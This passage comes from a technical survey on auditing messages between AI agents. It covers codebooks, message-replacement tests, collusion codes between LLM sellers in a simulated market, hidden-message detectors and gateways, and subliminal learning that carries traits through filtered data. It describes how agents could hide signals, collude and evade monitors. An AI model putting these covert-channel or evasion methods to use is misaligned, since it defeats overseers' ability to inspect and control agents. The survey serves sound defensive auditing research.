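Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, used the same kind of codebook to study V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the vectors for hidden parts of a video. Liu left the model unchanged and rounded its vectors afterwards, as an outside observer. V-JEPA 2 turns a short clip into 1,568 vectors, one for each small patch of the picture over two frames. Liu trained a codebook of eight entries on these vectors and labelled each clip with its most common code. The probe ended up using five of the eight entries.

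The experiment compared the codes for pairs of activities. Nearly all archery clips received code 5, as did about 90 percent of bowling clips, with the rest receiving code 4. About 70 percent of marching clips received code 5, 20 percent code 4 and 10 percent code 3. Liu used chi-squared tests, which compare the count of each code in each category with the count expected if codes and categories were unrelated. The p-value was about 0.0001 for both archery against bowling and kite flying against high jumping, and below 10⁻¹⁰ for marching against archery.

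These differences are statistically significant but tiny. Liu measured them by the mutual information between a clip's code and its activity, which can be at most one bit when there are two activities. The reported values were 0.036 bits for the first two pairs and 0.117 for the third, but the frequencies above give about 0.05 and 0.17 bits. The published figures match these values in nats, a unit about 1.44 times as large. Someone who used the code to guess between archery and bowling would be right about 55 percent of the time.

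Even the statistical significance is doubtful, because the tests treat patches from the same video as independent, as Liu acknowledges, and there were only about ten videos per category. With ten, the difference between archery and bowling amounts to one video, and the difference between archery and marching to three. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p-values of 1 and 0.21 for those counts, so neither is good evidence of a real difference between the categories. An earlier version of the probe, which averaged the patches in each frame, also found no significant difference between archery and bowling.

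Liu argues that codes let an auditor test claims, such as that two clips are alike because both received code 5. But Liu concedes that an index "has no intrinsic meaning" and that someone has to establish its meaning by checking which conditions it occurs with. In this experiment, those conditions were the dataset's activity labels. The labels can't distinguish a code for how people grip an object from a code for being indoors, since archery and bowling differ in both.

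### Naming codes from their surroundings

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, named the codes that their simulated search-and-rescue agents sent. Each agent could see a small part of a grid and send one of 16 codes. A team of four succeeded in 39 percent of trials, compared with 14 percent without communication. The entropy of the codes was 3.1 bits out of a possible 4, so the agents were using most of the codebook.

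The researchers used clustering to sort the codes into four topics. Codes 1 to 4 were mainly about discovering targets, 5 to 8 about avoiding obstacles, 9 to 12 about requests for coordination and 13 to 16 about status updates. Training is unlikely to have numbered the codes in such neat blocks, so the researchers probably renumbered them after sorting. They give little detail on how they formed the clusters or chose the topic names, so it is hard to judge how well the names fit. The agents also sent about 15 messages in the three steps around a discovery and almost none during routine movement. An auditor could therefore notice discoveries by counting messages, without interpreting any code.

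Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, explain more fully how to name codes, though their codes are inside a single model. They retrained language models to replace the usual vector at chosen points in each layer with the sum of a few codebook vectors. Because each code is either on or off, a person can list the texts in which it is on and look for what they have in common. A code that comes on mainly around "candle", "matches" and "lighters" may be related to fire.

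The first test used number sequences from an artificial system with 100 known states. A code that appeared to represent a state was right 97.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.5 percent for the best single neuron. Models trained on children's stories and Wikipedia had codes for months of the year, names beginning with B, and fighting. The fighting code could activate on the word "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, so a dictionary that paired codes with individual words would have missed it.

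The researchers also checked their interpretations by switching codes on. When they turned on the codes they had linked to fire, the share of stories that mentioned fire rose from 2.5 to 100 percent. This is much stronger evidence than a frequency table or a cluster name, though the researchers had chosen codes that seemed interpretable.

The comparison with single neurons may also make codes look better than they are, because an auditor of vectors can search for directions that combine many neurons. The codebooks lowered the accuracy of the larger model, which has 410 million parameters. It predicted 50.5 percent of tokens correctly without them and 46.7 percent with them, level with an ordinary model of 160 million parameters.

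### Labelling the planner's codes

An auditor could apply the same approach to the planner's 64 codes by recording facts about each task, such as which room the mug was in, and checking which codes appear with which facts. Because the codes are discrete, the auditor only has to fill in a table of counts. For vectors, the auditor would train a small classifier, or probe, to predict each fact from the hidden states, which requires the same labels but more work.

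With 20 facts, there are 1,280 pairs of a code and a fact, and about 13 of them would pass a test at the 0.01 level by chance even if the codes were unrelated to every fact. To keep the chance of any false match below 1 percent, the auditor could require a p-value below 0.01/1,280, or about 0.000008. The auditor should also treat each task as one observation, because 64 codes about the same mug are no more independent than patches of the same video. If a code stands for something that isn't among the 20 facts, the table may link it to whichever listed fact usually accompanies it, as could have happened with the networks that seemed to be naming dogs and cars.

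## Replacing logged messages to learn what they do to the receiver

An auditor who finds that code 17 usually appears when the mug is in the kitchen still doesn't know whether the executor uses the code. The executor might ignore it and find the mug by looking around. If the auditor can run a copy of the executor, they can give it the same logged input with a different code in place of 17 and see whether it acts differently. This method, called message replacement, also works when the messages are words or vectors.

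### The procedure

Suppose the log shows that the executor received code 17 and went to the kitchen. The auditor can test the code as follows:

1. Collect everything the executor had in its input at that moment, including its instructions, the earlier messages and what it could see. All of this stays fixed.
2. Run the executor several times on the unchanged input and record which room it goes to.
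3. Do the same again, to find out how much identical runs differ.
4. Replace code 17 with another code, such as 40, and run the executor the same number of times.
5. Compute the total variation distance between the rooms chosen in steps 2 and 4, and subtract the distance between those chosen in steps 2 and 3.
6. Repeat this for many logged messages and average the results.

Say the executor receives the logged code in two sets of five runs. It goes to the kitchen in four runs of the first set and three of the second, and otherwise to the hall. With code 40 instead, it goes to the hall every time. The share of runs ending in the kitchen is 0.8 lower than in the first set, but the two sets with the logged code differ by 0.2, so the estimated effect is 0.6. Without the subtraction, an executor that ignored the codes and picked one of the two rooms at random would seem to respond to them, because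 two sets of five such runs differ by about 0.25 on average.

The copy has to be of the model that received the message. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) trained the pairs of agents mentioned earlier to choose the better of two tools for a fruit. The pairs chose correctly 97.4 percent of the time. When an agent played with a copy of itself instead of its partner, accuracy fell to 67 percent, below the 88.5 percent that pairs reached without communicating. An auditor therefore can't assume that a copy of the planner will react to the codes as the executor does.

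### Signalling, listening and influence

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening, which people often conflate. A sender shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. A receiver shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than it would with no message.

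Their experiment produced signalling without listening. Two small networks played a game whose payoffs changed every round, and each sent a symbol before both acted. In the smallest version, with two actions and four symbols, a network's symbol carried about 0.29 bits about its own next action. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the other network. The original symbols still carried about 0.29 bits, although the other network never received them. This happened because each network computed its action and its symbol from the same internal layers. Those layers had learned to separate situations by the best action, so the symbols reflected the action as a by-product. When separate networks produced the actions and the symbols, the figure dropped to 0.04 bits.

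A language model also computes its messages and plans from the same layers. A table linking the planner's codes to the mug's location could therefore be accurate even if the executor never uses the codes.

A table of codes against turns can also hide a code's effect. Suppose code 17 means "go back the way you came". The executor would turn left in some places and right in others, so the table might show no relation even though the executor followed the code every time. Replacing the code within one logged situation avoids this problem.

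Lowe and colleagues measure listening by the causal influence of communication (CIC). For one situation, it is

CIC = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a|m) log₂( p(a|m) / p(a) )

Here p(m) is the probability that the sender would send message m in that situation, and p(a|m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a when the auditor supplies m. p(a), the overall probability of action a, is the average of p(a|m) weighted by p(m). The auditor averages the result over many situations.

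Suppose the planner is equally likely to send any of four codes, and the executor responds as the table shows.

| Code supplied | Executor goes to the kitchen | Executor goes to the hall | Shift from its average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.678 bits |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0.678 bits |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 1.415 bits |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0.047 bits |

On average, the executor goes to the kitchen 62.5 percent of the time and to the hall 37.5 percent. After code 3 it always goes to the hall, so that code's shift is log₂(1/0.375) = 1.415 bits. The CIC is the average of the last column, 0.70 bits, and would be zero if the executor ignored the codes. The table also shows that codes 1 and 2 are interchangeable in this situation, which counting the codes could not reveal.

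Lowe and colleagues found that messages had almost no influence on the receiver in their own games. For four symbols, they list 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, as the value for messages with no effect, although the formula gives zero. The average was only slightly higher, at 1.408.

CIC can be misleadingly small when the sender nearly always sends the same message. If the planner sent code 1 in 97 percent of cases and each of the others in 1 percent, the CIC would fall from 0.70 to 0.10 bits, even though the executor responded to every code exactly as before. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore give every symbol the same weight when they calculate the receiver's average response, and report the shift for the message actually sent. With four codes, this is the last column of the table, however often the planner sends each code. This version is more useful to an auditor worried about a rare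 code for deleting backups. However, it includes codes the planner might never send in that situation, and the executor's reaction to those may be of little practical interest.

### A learned code that controls an action

Liu Hung Ming, who also wrote *AI Mother Tongue*, used message replacement in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) to study codes that two networks had learned. The sender saw a private label, and the receiver had to choose between two actions using only the message. Over six runs of 100,000 decisions each, the receiver was right 99.9 percent of the time with the real message, 50.3 percent with a shuffled one and 50.0 percent with none. Replacing the message while holding everything else fixed changed the probability of the receiver's action by an average of 0.998, out of a maximum of 1.

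The receiver could succeed at the task only by using the messages, so the near-perfect score mainly confirms that the method detects influence where it must exist. Liu also states that the result doesn't give the symbols a meaning that people could interpret. In one run, a separate analysis found that the message's second symbol carried almost all the information about whether the label was odd or even. An auditor who didn't know about the labels would have learned that the second symbol controls the action, but not what it indicates about the world.

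In one of Liu's earlier attempts, numbers from the sender's network could reach the receiver without passing through the codebook. An auditor who replaced only the codes in such a system would underestimate what the sender conveys, because those numbers would still get through. In another attempt, the networks had received only 79 training updates, and replacing the message changed the action's probability by less than 0.001. A result near zero can mean that the models haven't learned to use the channel yet, so an auditor would have to repeat the test after further training.

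### Rewording a message for a partner and an outsider

When messages are in English, an auditor can also replace one with a paraphrase, as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' test, to check whether the wording carries a private signal, for example in its first letter. In October 2026, Denamganaï proposed a version that accounts for the effect of unfamiliar phrasing by giving the same messages to an outsider. The outsider is a fresh copy of the receiving model with the same role and public history, but without the receiver's private instructions or notes. The test measures how much more the paraphrase changes the receiver's actions than the outsider's.

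Denamganaï tested replacing logged messages in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all run by a DeepSeek model. Each hour, a seller could set a price and send a message that the other sellers would read. In the markets with a private code, one seller's messages began with S to tell a partner to hold its price, or with L to tell it to lower the price. The messages came from a script of eight ordinary remarks, each with one version starting with S and another starting with L. After each replay, the software recorded whether the receiving seller lowered, held or raised its price, or withdrew its offer.

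There were five kinds of market. The last two rows of the table come from different hours of the same markets.

| What the two sellers shared | Gap between partner and outsider | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| A joint bonus, with neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| A joint bonus, with intentions stated openly | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| A joint bonus and the code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
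| The same, with a stated intention that agreed with the code | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| The same, with a stated intention that contradicted the code | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

The gap was large wherever there was a code and close to zero elsewhere. In an earlier analysis of the markets with a code and no stated intention, paraphrasing changed the partner's actions by 0.615 and the outsider's by 0.000. The replays were also reasonably faithful, since without edits the partner's most common reply matched its logged action in 84 percent of the turns checked in the earlier markets and 92 percent in the later ones. Each row of the table took 1,840 replays for 40 logged messages.

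A language model that read only the first seller's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. That seller's script produced the same kinds of messages with and without the code, so reading them alone couldn't reveal collusion. When the model read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody was colluding, because the unscripted sellers talked openly about minimum prices. The earlier proof that some hidden signals are undetectable doesn't rule out the replacement test, which looks at what the receiver does.

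The test can't detect a code that depends on what a message is about. If a seller mentioned the weather to mean "hold" and demand to mean "lower", a good paraphrase would keep the topic, and the partner would act as before. Denamganaï proves that the gap is zero whenever both listeners respond only to meaning and the paraphrase preserves it perfectly. The experiment also used a code that the partner had been told to follow, and neither seller tried to evade the test. A pair that expected edited messages could agree on a way to authenticate real ones.

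Another difficulty arises if training has put a private code into the weights that the planner and executor share. An outsider built from those weights would also have the code, which would shrink the gap.

The test doesn't carry over well to the 64 codes. Nobody can paraphrase them, and an outsider that had never learned them would have the same problem as Anwar and colleagues' Sentinel.

### Swapping vectors between problems

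An auditor can test a vector message, which can't be paraphrased, by replacing it with one the sender produced for a different problem. The replacement has the usual form and statistics, so only its content is wrong. In July 2026, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* applied this to LatentMAS, the system in which models pass each other KV caches. The study compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the real message, and with messages of similar length about other problems. This separates the part of the real message's accuracy gain that another problem's message also provides from the part that depends on the right content.

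| Model and test | Total gain from the message | Kept with another problem's message | Due to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 points | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 points | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 points | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 points | +3.96 | −2.29 |

In the first row, more than half of the 15-point gain remained when the receiver got a message about the wrong problem. Someone who saw only the improved score could easily have credited the whole gain to the sender's ideas. In the third row, the message has two opposite effects that nearly cancel, so the total is close to zero.

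The numbers are uncertain, especially on MATH-500. The first row comes from a single run on 60 problems, so 15 points is nine problems. The 95 percent interval for the content effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points.

The study also let the receiver write a message to itself with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, though the difference could be chance. So even when a message's content is useful, that doesn't show that a second model was needed. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 10 points lower with its own message than with the sender's, and about 8 points lower than with messages about other problems. This last result is hard to explain and may reflect the sample of 40 problems more than the channel.

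In August, a larger study, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), also replaced LatentMAS's caches with those from other problems, using 500 problems and five runs for each standard test. For three sizes of Qwen3, the right cache's advantage over the wrong one ranged from −0.44 to +1.52 points. The data ruled out an average difference of more than 2.8 points, LatentMAS's reported advantage over text. The largest difference, +1.52, was for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, where the July study had estimated 5.17. The August estimate is better because it is based on many more answers, although the problems came from GSM8K's training set and the model may have seen some of them before.

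Despite these small differences, the receiver was clearly reading the cache. Cheng and colleagues also gave the sender four made-up facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and asked the receiver which of the four names went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache of facts that couldn't answer the question, it scored 23 to 25 percent, about the same as guessing. With a cache from a different question, it scored about 11 percent, because it usually gave the answer that fitted the other question. On the standard tests, the receiver could probably solve most of the problems without help, which would explain the small differences there.

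An auditor should therefore be careful about a null result. If the executor can see the mug, replacing the planner's message may change nothing, even if the executor would follow the same message when it couldn't see the mug.

The test with made-up facts also showed differences between channels that look similar in a log. The receiver scored higher with the right cache than with one from another question, by 89 points in LatentMAS and by 9 in KVComm, which passes on only 11 of the model's 36 layers in this setup. In Cache-to-Cache, where a trained network converts one model's cache for another, the difference averaged 0.3 points and changed sign between runs. A cache that takes up megabytes can evidently fail to deliver four short facts, though Cheng and colleagues tested only one configuration of each method, and a retrained version might do better.

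In October, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of model in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*: the diffusion language model, which starts with a masked text and revises it repeatedly instead of writing one token after another. The agents sent each other four vectors of 128 numbers each.

| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example |
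|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Looking up a code in the other agent's table | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions with the evidence split between agents | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

On the science questions, the receiver did much worse with the wrong message than with none, so it was relying on the content. Gazzaev and colleagues also changed single facts on the sender's side. In the lookup task, the receiver gave the answer that matched the changed fact every time. They point out that this tests what a message does without translating it into words. The effects are larger than in LatentMAS partly because the researchers trained the channel on each task, and for the first task the training directly rewarded messages that worked only for the right example.

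The lookup task also shows why an auditor may have to look beyond the receiver's next action. One agent knew which entry it needed, and the other had the table. The first message was a request, and its effect appeared only in the reply. Lowe and colleagues calculate CIC over a single step, so an auditor would have to continue the replay through the later messages to see how the request affected the final answer.

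### What a finite set of codes adds

The vector studies could all replace messages, so the method doesn't depend on discreteness. With codes, the auditor can also try every alternative at a given position. The planner's message has 64 positions, each with 63 alternative codes, which makes 4,032 possible single changes. At five runs each, that is about 20,000 runs of the executor, a reasonable amount of work for one important message. The same search in English would involve 9.6 million changes, most of which would produce nonsense. With vectors, the auditor couldn't try every alternative, since each position could hold any of up to 2^65,536 vectors.

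Testing all 4,032 changes will also produce false alarms. If the executor ignored the codes and chose between two rooms at random, five runs would all end in the same room about one time in 16, so around 250 of the changes would seem to have a consistent effect. The auditor can retest those with more runs. An auditor with the weights can also read the executor's next-token probabilities directly and avoid some of the sampling.

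Codes also make it easier to choose a replacement the receiver can handle. Every code has a row in the executor's embedding table and probably appeared in the executor's training, whereas altered vectors can be unlike any input the receiver was trained on. On a set of medical questions, Cheng and colleagues found that filling the cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points, while using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by 0.4. With random numbers that had the same average and spread as the real cache, the model got none of 2,500 answers right. An auditor who had tried only zeros or random numbers might have concluded that the receiver depended heavily on the content of the sender's message. Lowe and colleagues warned in 2019 that a network can fail on a blank message simply because it never received one in training.

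Using real messages from other problems largely solves this problem for vectors. Codes aren't entirely free of it either, because the executor may have received the rarest codes only a few times, and even a familiar code can be unusual in its new position, as in Ramji and colleagues' shuffled strings.

An auditor can also find out which parts of a vector message matter. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* proposes starting with a message from another problem and restoring selected parts of the real one, such as a few positions or layers. The score is the share of the original effect that returns, from 0 to 1. The auditor could do the same with codes, one position at a time.

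Replacing one code at a time can miss effects that depend on several codes. If the planner has written the code for "kitchen" twice, replacing either copy may change nothing, because the executor can still read the other. To catch this, the auditor has to change two positions at once, which gives eight million combinations. Changing three at once gives ten billion, and there are 2^384 possible messages in all. If a particular run of six codes made the executor delete the backups, the auditor would have to find it among 69 billion possible runs, unless it had already appeared in the log.

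Long messages also cause statistical problems. Liu tried to measure how much whole messages revealed about the private label and got one bit, the maximum. But almost every message was different, and when each message occurs only once, a table can match messages to labels perfectly even if the two are unrelated. Liu replaced this measurement with a separate test for each position in the message.

Even after trying every single-code replacement, the auditor still has to interpret the effects. Suppose replacing code 17 with code 40 always sends the executor to the hall instead of the kitchen. Code 17 could mean "kitchen", "the nearest room" or "turn left". The auditor can narrow this down by also changing the situation, such as by replaying the message in a house where the kitchen is on the right. But each replay tests the code in only one situation. If code 17 also means "delete the backups"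 whenever the executor has an administrator's password, the auditor will find out only by running a replay in which the executor has one.

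## Trials of filters and anomaly detectors

An operator who can't replay code 17 in every situation can stop it from reaching the executor. A gateway between the models can block certain symbols, restrict messages to a fixed format, rewrite each message, or hold back messages that a detector flags.

### Blocking, restricting and rewriting

If the operator controls the planner, its software can block a token before the planner writes it. It sets the token's score to minus infinity, which makes the probability zero, and softmax then divides the remaining probability among the allowed tokens:

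p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ, where j runs over the allowed tokens

In the earlier example, "kitchen" had a probability of 0.6, "hall" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. Blocking "kitchen" raises the probability of "hall" to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the operator doesn't control the planner, a gateway can reject any message that contains a token on the list. Both methods keep blocked tokens from reaching the executor, however the planner was trained.

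A fixed format uses a different list at each position. For example, the first position might have to hold one of four room codes and the second a code for either "search" or "skip", which allows only eight messages.

Rewriting puts different versions of a message into one standard form. The partner-outsider test uses it to detect a private signal, and a gateway can use it to remove one. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a gateway that deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and puts the fields of structured data into a standard order. Stronger settings have a language model rephrase the whole message or replace synonyms with one standard word. If every "couch" becomes "sofa", for example, the planner can't signal by choosing between them.

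Blocking a code is simpler than blocking an English word. A model can spell "kitchen" with several smaller tokens, so the gateway has to check the decoded text as well as the token numbers. Code 17 has no alternative spelling, so checking the token numbers is enough. But if the developer retrains the two models with code 17 blocked, they may learn to use another code for the kitchen. Blocking one code lowers the message's maximum capacity only from 384 bits to 382.5.

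The operator can therefore guarantee that a blocked symbol never passes, but can only hope that a blocked topic never does.

### Why a filter on form can't settle meaning

A filter examines only the messages, which, like the log, don't contain the convention that gives them their meaning. If the operator blocks the message that the two models use for "delete the backups", they can use any other allowed message instead. Even if only one message is allowed, the planner can choose whether to send it, so Metere treats one bit as the least that can leak.

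Examining the executor as well doesn't solve the problem in general. If the executor can run code, a message may contain a program. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it will have a particular effect. A gateway can still recognize many harmful programs, or refuse all programs.

The usual reply is that a narrow format still limits how much each message can carry, to 3 bits for the eight messages above. The two models could attach a private meaning to each of the eight, but the planner couldn't send an encryption key in one message. Ghanem makes a similar point about the tools agents use. An interface that accepts only structured inputs and standardizes them leaves less room for a hidden signal than one that accepts free text.

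### A preference that passed through number filters

The main experimental test of filtering by content comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, describe the original design:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
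2. The teacher writes number sequences.
3. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait.
4. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on what remains.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favorite animal.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that the filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the sequences. Each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. After training, the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before.

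Cloud and colleagues also used teachers with broadly harmful behavior and blocked numbers with negative associations. The students still picked up harmful behavior. No blocked number reached a student, as the filter guaranteed, but the trait didn't depend on those numbers. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) used a similar list, which contained 666, 911, 187, 13, 420 and 69.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) have since reproduced the effect with openly available models and extended it to politicians in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent after training on numbers from an unbiased teacher. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on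 numbers from teachers that favored them, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary language under a much stricter filter. Their teachers, copies of GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased sentences the researchers supplied. Another model scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed words related to the animal, except where the sentences were about it. A second model later rejected only about 2 percent of the accepted paraphrases it checked. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often students trained on these paraphrases chose the animal than students trained on an unbiased teacher's paraphrases.

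| Teacher's favorite animal | Paraphrases about other subjects | Paraphrases hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

Some students were trained on faithful paraphrases of sentences hostile to dolphins, including one that called them vicious bullies. These students showed nearly as strong a preference for dolphins as students trained on text about software and microscopes. A reader checking these messages for meaning would have found nothing wrong or expected the opposite effect.

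A trait can also pass through the filter repeatedly. Vo and colleagues trained a model to favor owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it generated, and repeated this for ten generations. The filter passed only digits, spaces, commas, periods and hyphens. The first trained model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, the next generation in 55.6 percent and the tenth in 21.1 percent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. These rates come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because the filter kept most of their data, so a typical chain might transmit the trait less well. In a fourth chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly all of its data and the trait died out.

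### What the numbers carried

The trait could be in how often each number occurs, in the order of the numbers, or in both. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested frequencies alone. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 sequences from a biased teacher. They then took sequences from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, which removed any information in the order. These artificial sequences produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia, a family of small open models, and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

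In Pythia, then, an auditor's frequency table would contain much of what the student learned from, though the signal might still be hard to notice. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased Qwen teacher's sequences from an unbiased one's, it ranked a biased sequence above an unbiased one 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They conclude that the two kinds of sequence can't be meaningfully separated, but this holds only for single sequences. If the 3-point advantage is real and the classifier's scores are roughly normally distributed, averaging the scores of about 2,000 of the 10,000 sequences the student trains on would separate the two teachers with error rates of 1 percent. However, an auditor looking for an unknown trait wouldn't have the labelled examples of the teacher's bias that the classifier learned from.

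Tang and colleagues also tried a blocklist in a different kind of training, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens. When they removed 43 tokens for animal names from the calculation, a preference for bears still transferred, but much less strongly. They couldn't rule out that other words related to bears transmitted the remaining preference.

Researchers disagree about why subliminal learning happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues saw the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia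 model. They also found it between models with different architectures, where it was usually weak.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the instruction to love owls acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's hidden states, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) presents evidence against this. In its experiments, training such a vector directly on data from instructed teachers didn't reliably transfer the trait.

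The trait also depends on context, so an auditor who tests only a model's answers, in the wrong context, can easily miss it. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named wolves 97.9 percent of the time when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but 13 percent of the time with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9 percent. Without the default system prompt, Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although the models' hidden states were still shifted in the teacher's direction on every question.

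### Training on messages and reading them

Training changed the students' weights in all these experiments, whereas an executor usually only reads the planner's message, so the experiments don't show that reading a filtered message can pass on a trait. A student also typically sees 10,000 examples several times each, while the executor sees 64 tokens once. The results apply more directly if a developer later trains the executor on its logged messages, or trains a new model on logs from many agents. Checking those logs for forbidden words or topics would not make them safe to train on.

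Van der Weijden and colleagues expected the effect to weaken if the teacher could write only one-digit numbers. A sequence of up to ten numbers then carries at most about 33 bits, compared with 100 bits for numbers up to 999. Instead, the effect became stronger for nearly every animal. They suggest that having fewer distinct numbers concentrated the signal. Each sequence was still capped at about 33 bits, but 10,000 of them can carry 330,000 bits, and choosing one of ten animals takes fewer than four. A narrow format is therefore much better at limiting one message to an executor than at protecting a model trained on thousands of messages.

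### Detectors and their false alarms

A detector's success rate means little without its false-alarm rate, and many studies report only the first. Ghanem's August 2026 study of agent populations has the most ambitious design. It combines five kinds of evidence:

- how much the agents' outputs reveal about an outcome, such as who wins an auction, over repeated runs
- whether exchanging the agents' identities changes the pattern
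- token frequencies
- timing
- the agents' use of tools

The plan is to test the detector against agents that know its design and revise their signal after each round. But Ghanem states that the published results are placeholders, so there are no measured detection or false-alarm rates yet. The study also applies the earlier limits on detection to this setting. For example, if a signal shifts the distribution of what the detector sees by a relative entropy of 0.005, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 can catch at most 5.1 percent of cases.

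Metere tested the gateway with purpose-built encoders rather than live traffic. Each encoder hid random bits in an innocent message, the gateway processed the message, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. Metere measured the leftover capacity as the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits. Calculating capacity from the decoder's accuracy would make a closed channel look slightly open, because a decoder that guesses is rarely right exactly half the time in a small sample.

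In its default setting, the gateway made only changes classified as harmless. These removed all the capacity of signals in invisible characters, look-alike letters and field order, but none of the capacity of signals in spacing, punctuation, synonyms or encoded blocks of data. The average reduction over 11 text and timing channels was 60.2 percent. With every defense switched on it was 100 percent, a result that applies only to the encoders tested. Using every defense could also damage legitimate messages such as tables and long blocks of code. The default setting flagged every hidden signal it left in place, but every message in the text benchmark contained a hidden signal, so this doesn't show how often the gateway would flag messages without one.

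An auditor with the highest level of access can instead use detectors that read the sender's hidden states. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five models to hide secrets in ordinary text. Detectors set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate caught all five. They caught none after the models were further trained to avoid detection, but caught all five again on test prompts worded from a fixed template. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar weakness in detectors of collusion between agents, which ranked familiar schemes perfectly but did substantially worse on unfamiliar ones.

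### Finding a trait nobody has named

Two methods try to discover an unknown trait in training data that has already passed a filter. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the instruction that the teacher was given. If s is a possible instruction and s* the real one, the average number of bits needed to encode the teacher's output with the model under instruction s is

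L(s) = H + D(P_s* ‖ P_s)

The entropy of the teacher's output, H, doesn't depend on s, and the relative entropy D is zero for the real instruction. So the real instruction gives the lowest possible L, and almost any other instruction gives a higher one.

Trying every possible instruction would take far too long, so SALVE first adjusts 128 vectors in place of an instruction until the model predicts the data well. It then asks the model to state its instructions in words and builds the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data. Using number sequences from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE produced an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One earlier method did so in 7, and the others in none. All 20 runs used data from biased teachers, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

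SALVE also recovered traits from data that hadn't changed the student's behavior, so the numbers can contain information about a trait even when training on them doesn't pass it to the student. The method needs the weights of the model that wrote the data. An auditor with the planner's weights and logged prompts could try it on the 64 codes, although Hu and colleagues didn't test anything like this. It might recover a hidden instruction behind the messages, but it wouldn't show what code 17 means.

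In October 2026, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, introduced STIFLE, which examines how training changes the student's weights. Several datasets from one suspect teacher each train a separate copy of the same model. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should change each copy by a similar amount, while the skills the datasets teach should vary. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S describes how the changes vary together, the estimated direction of the trait is

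û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

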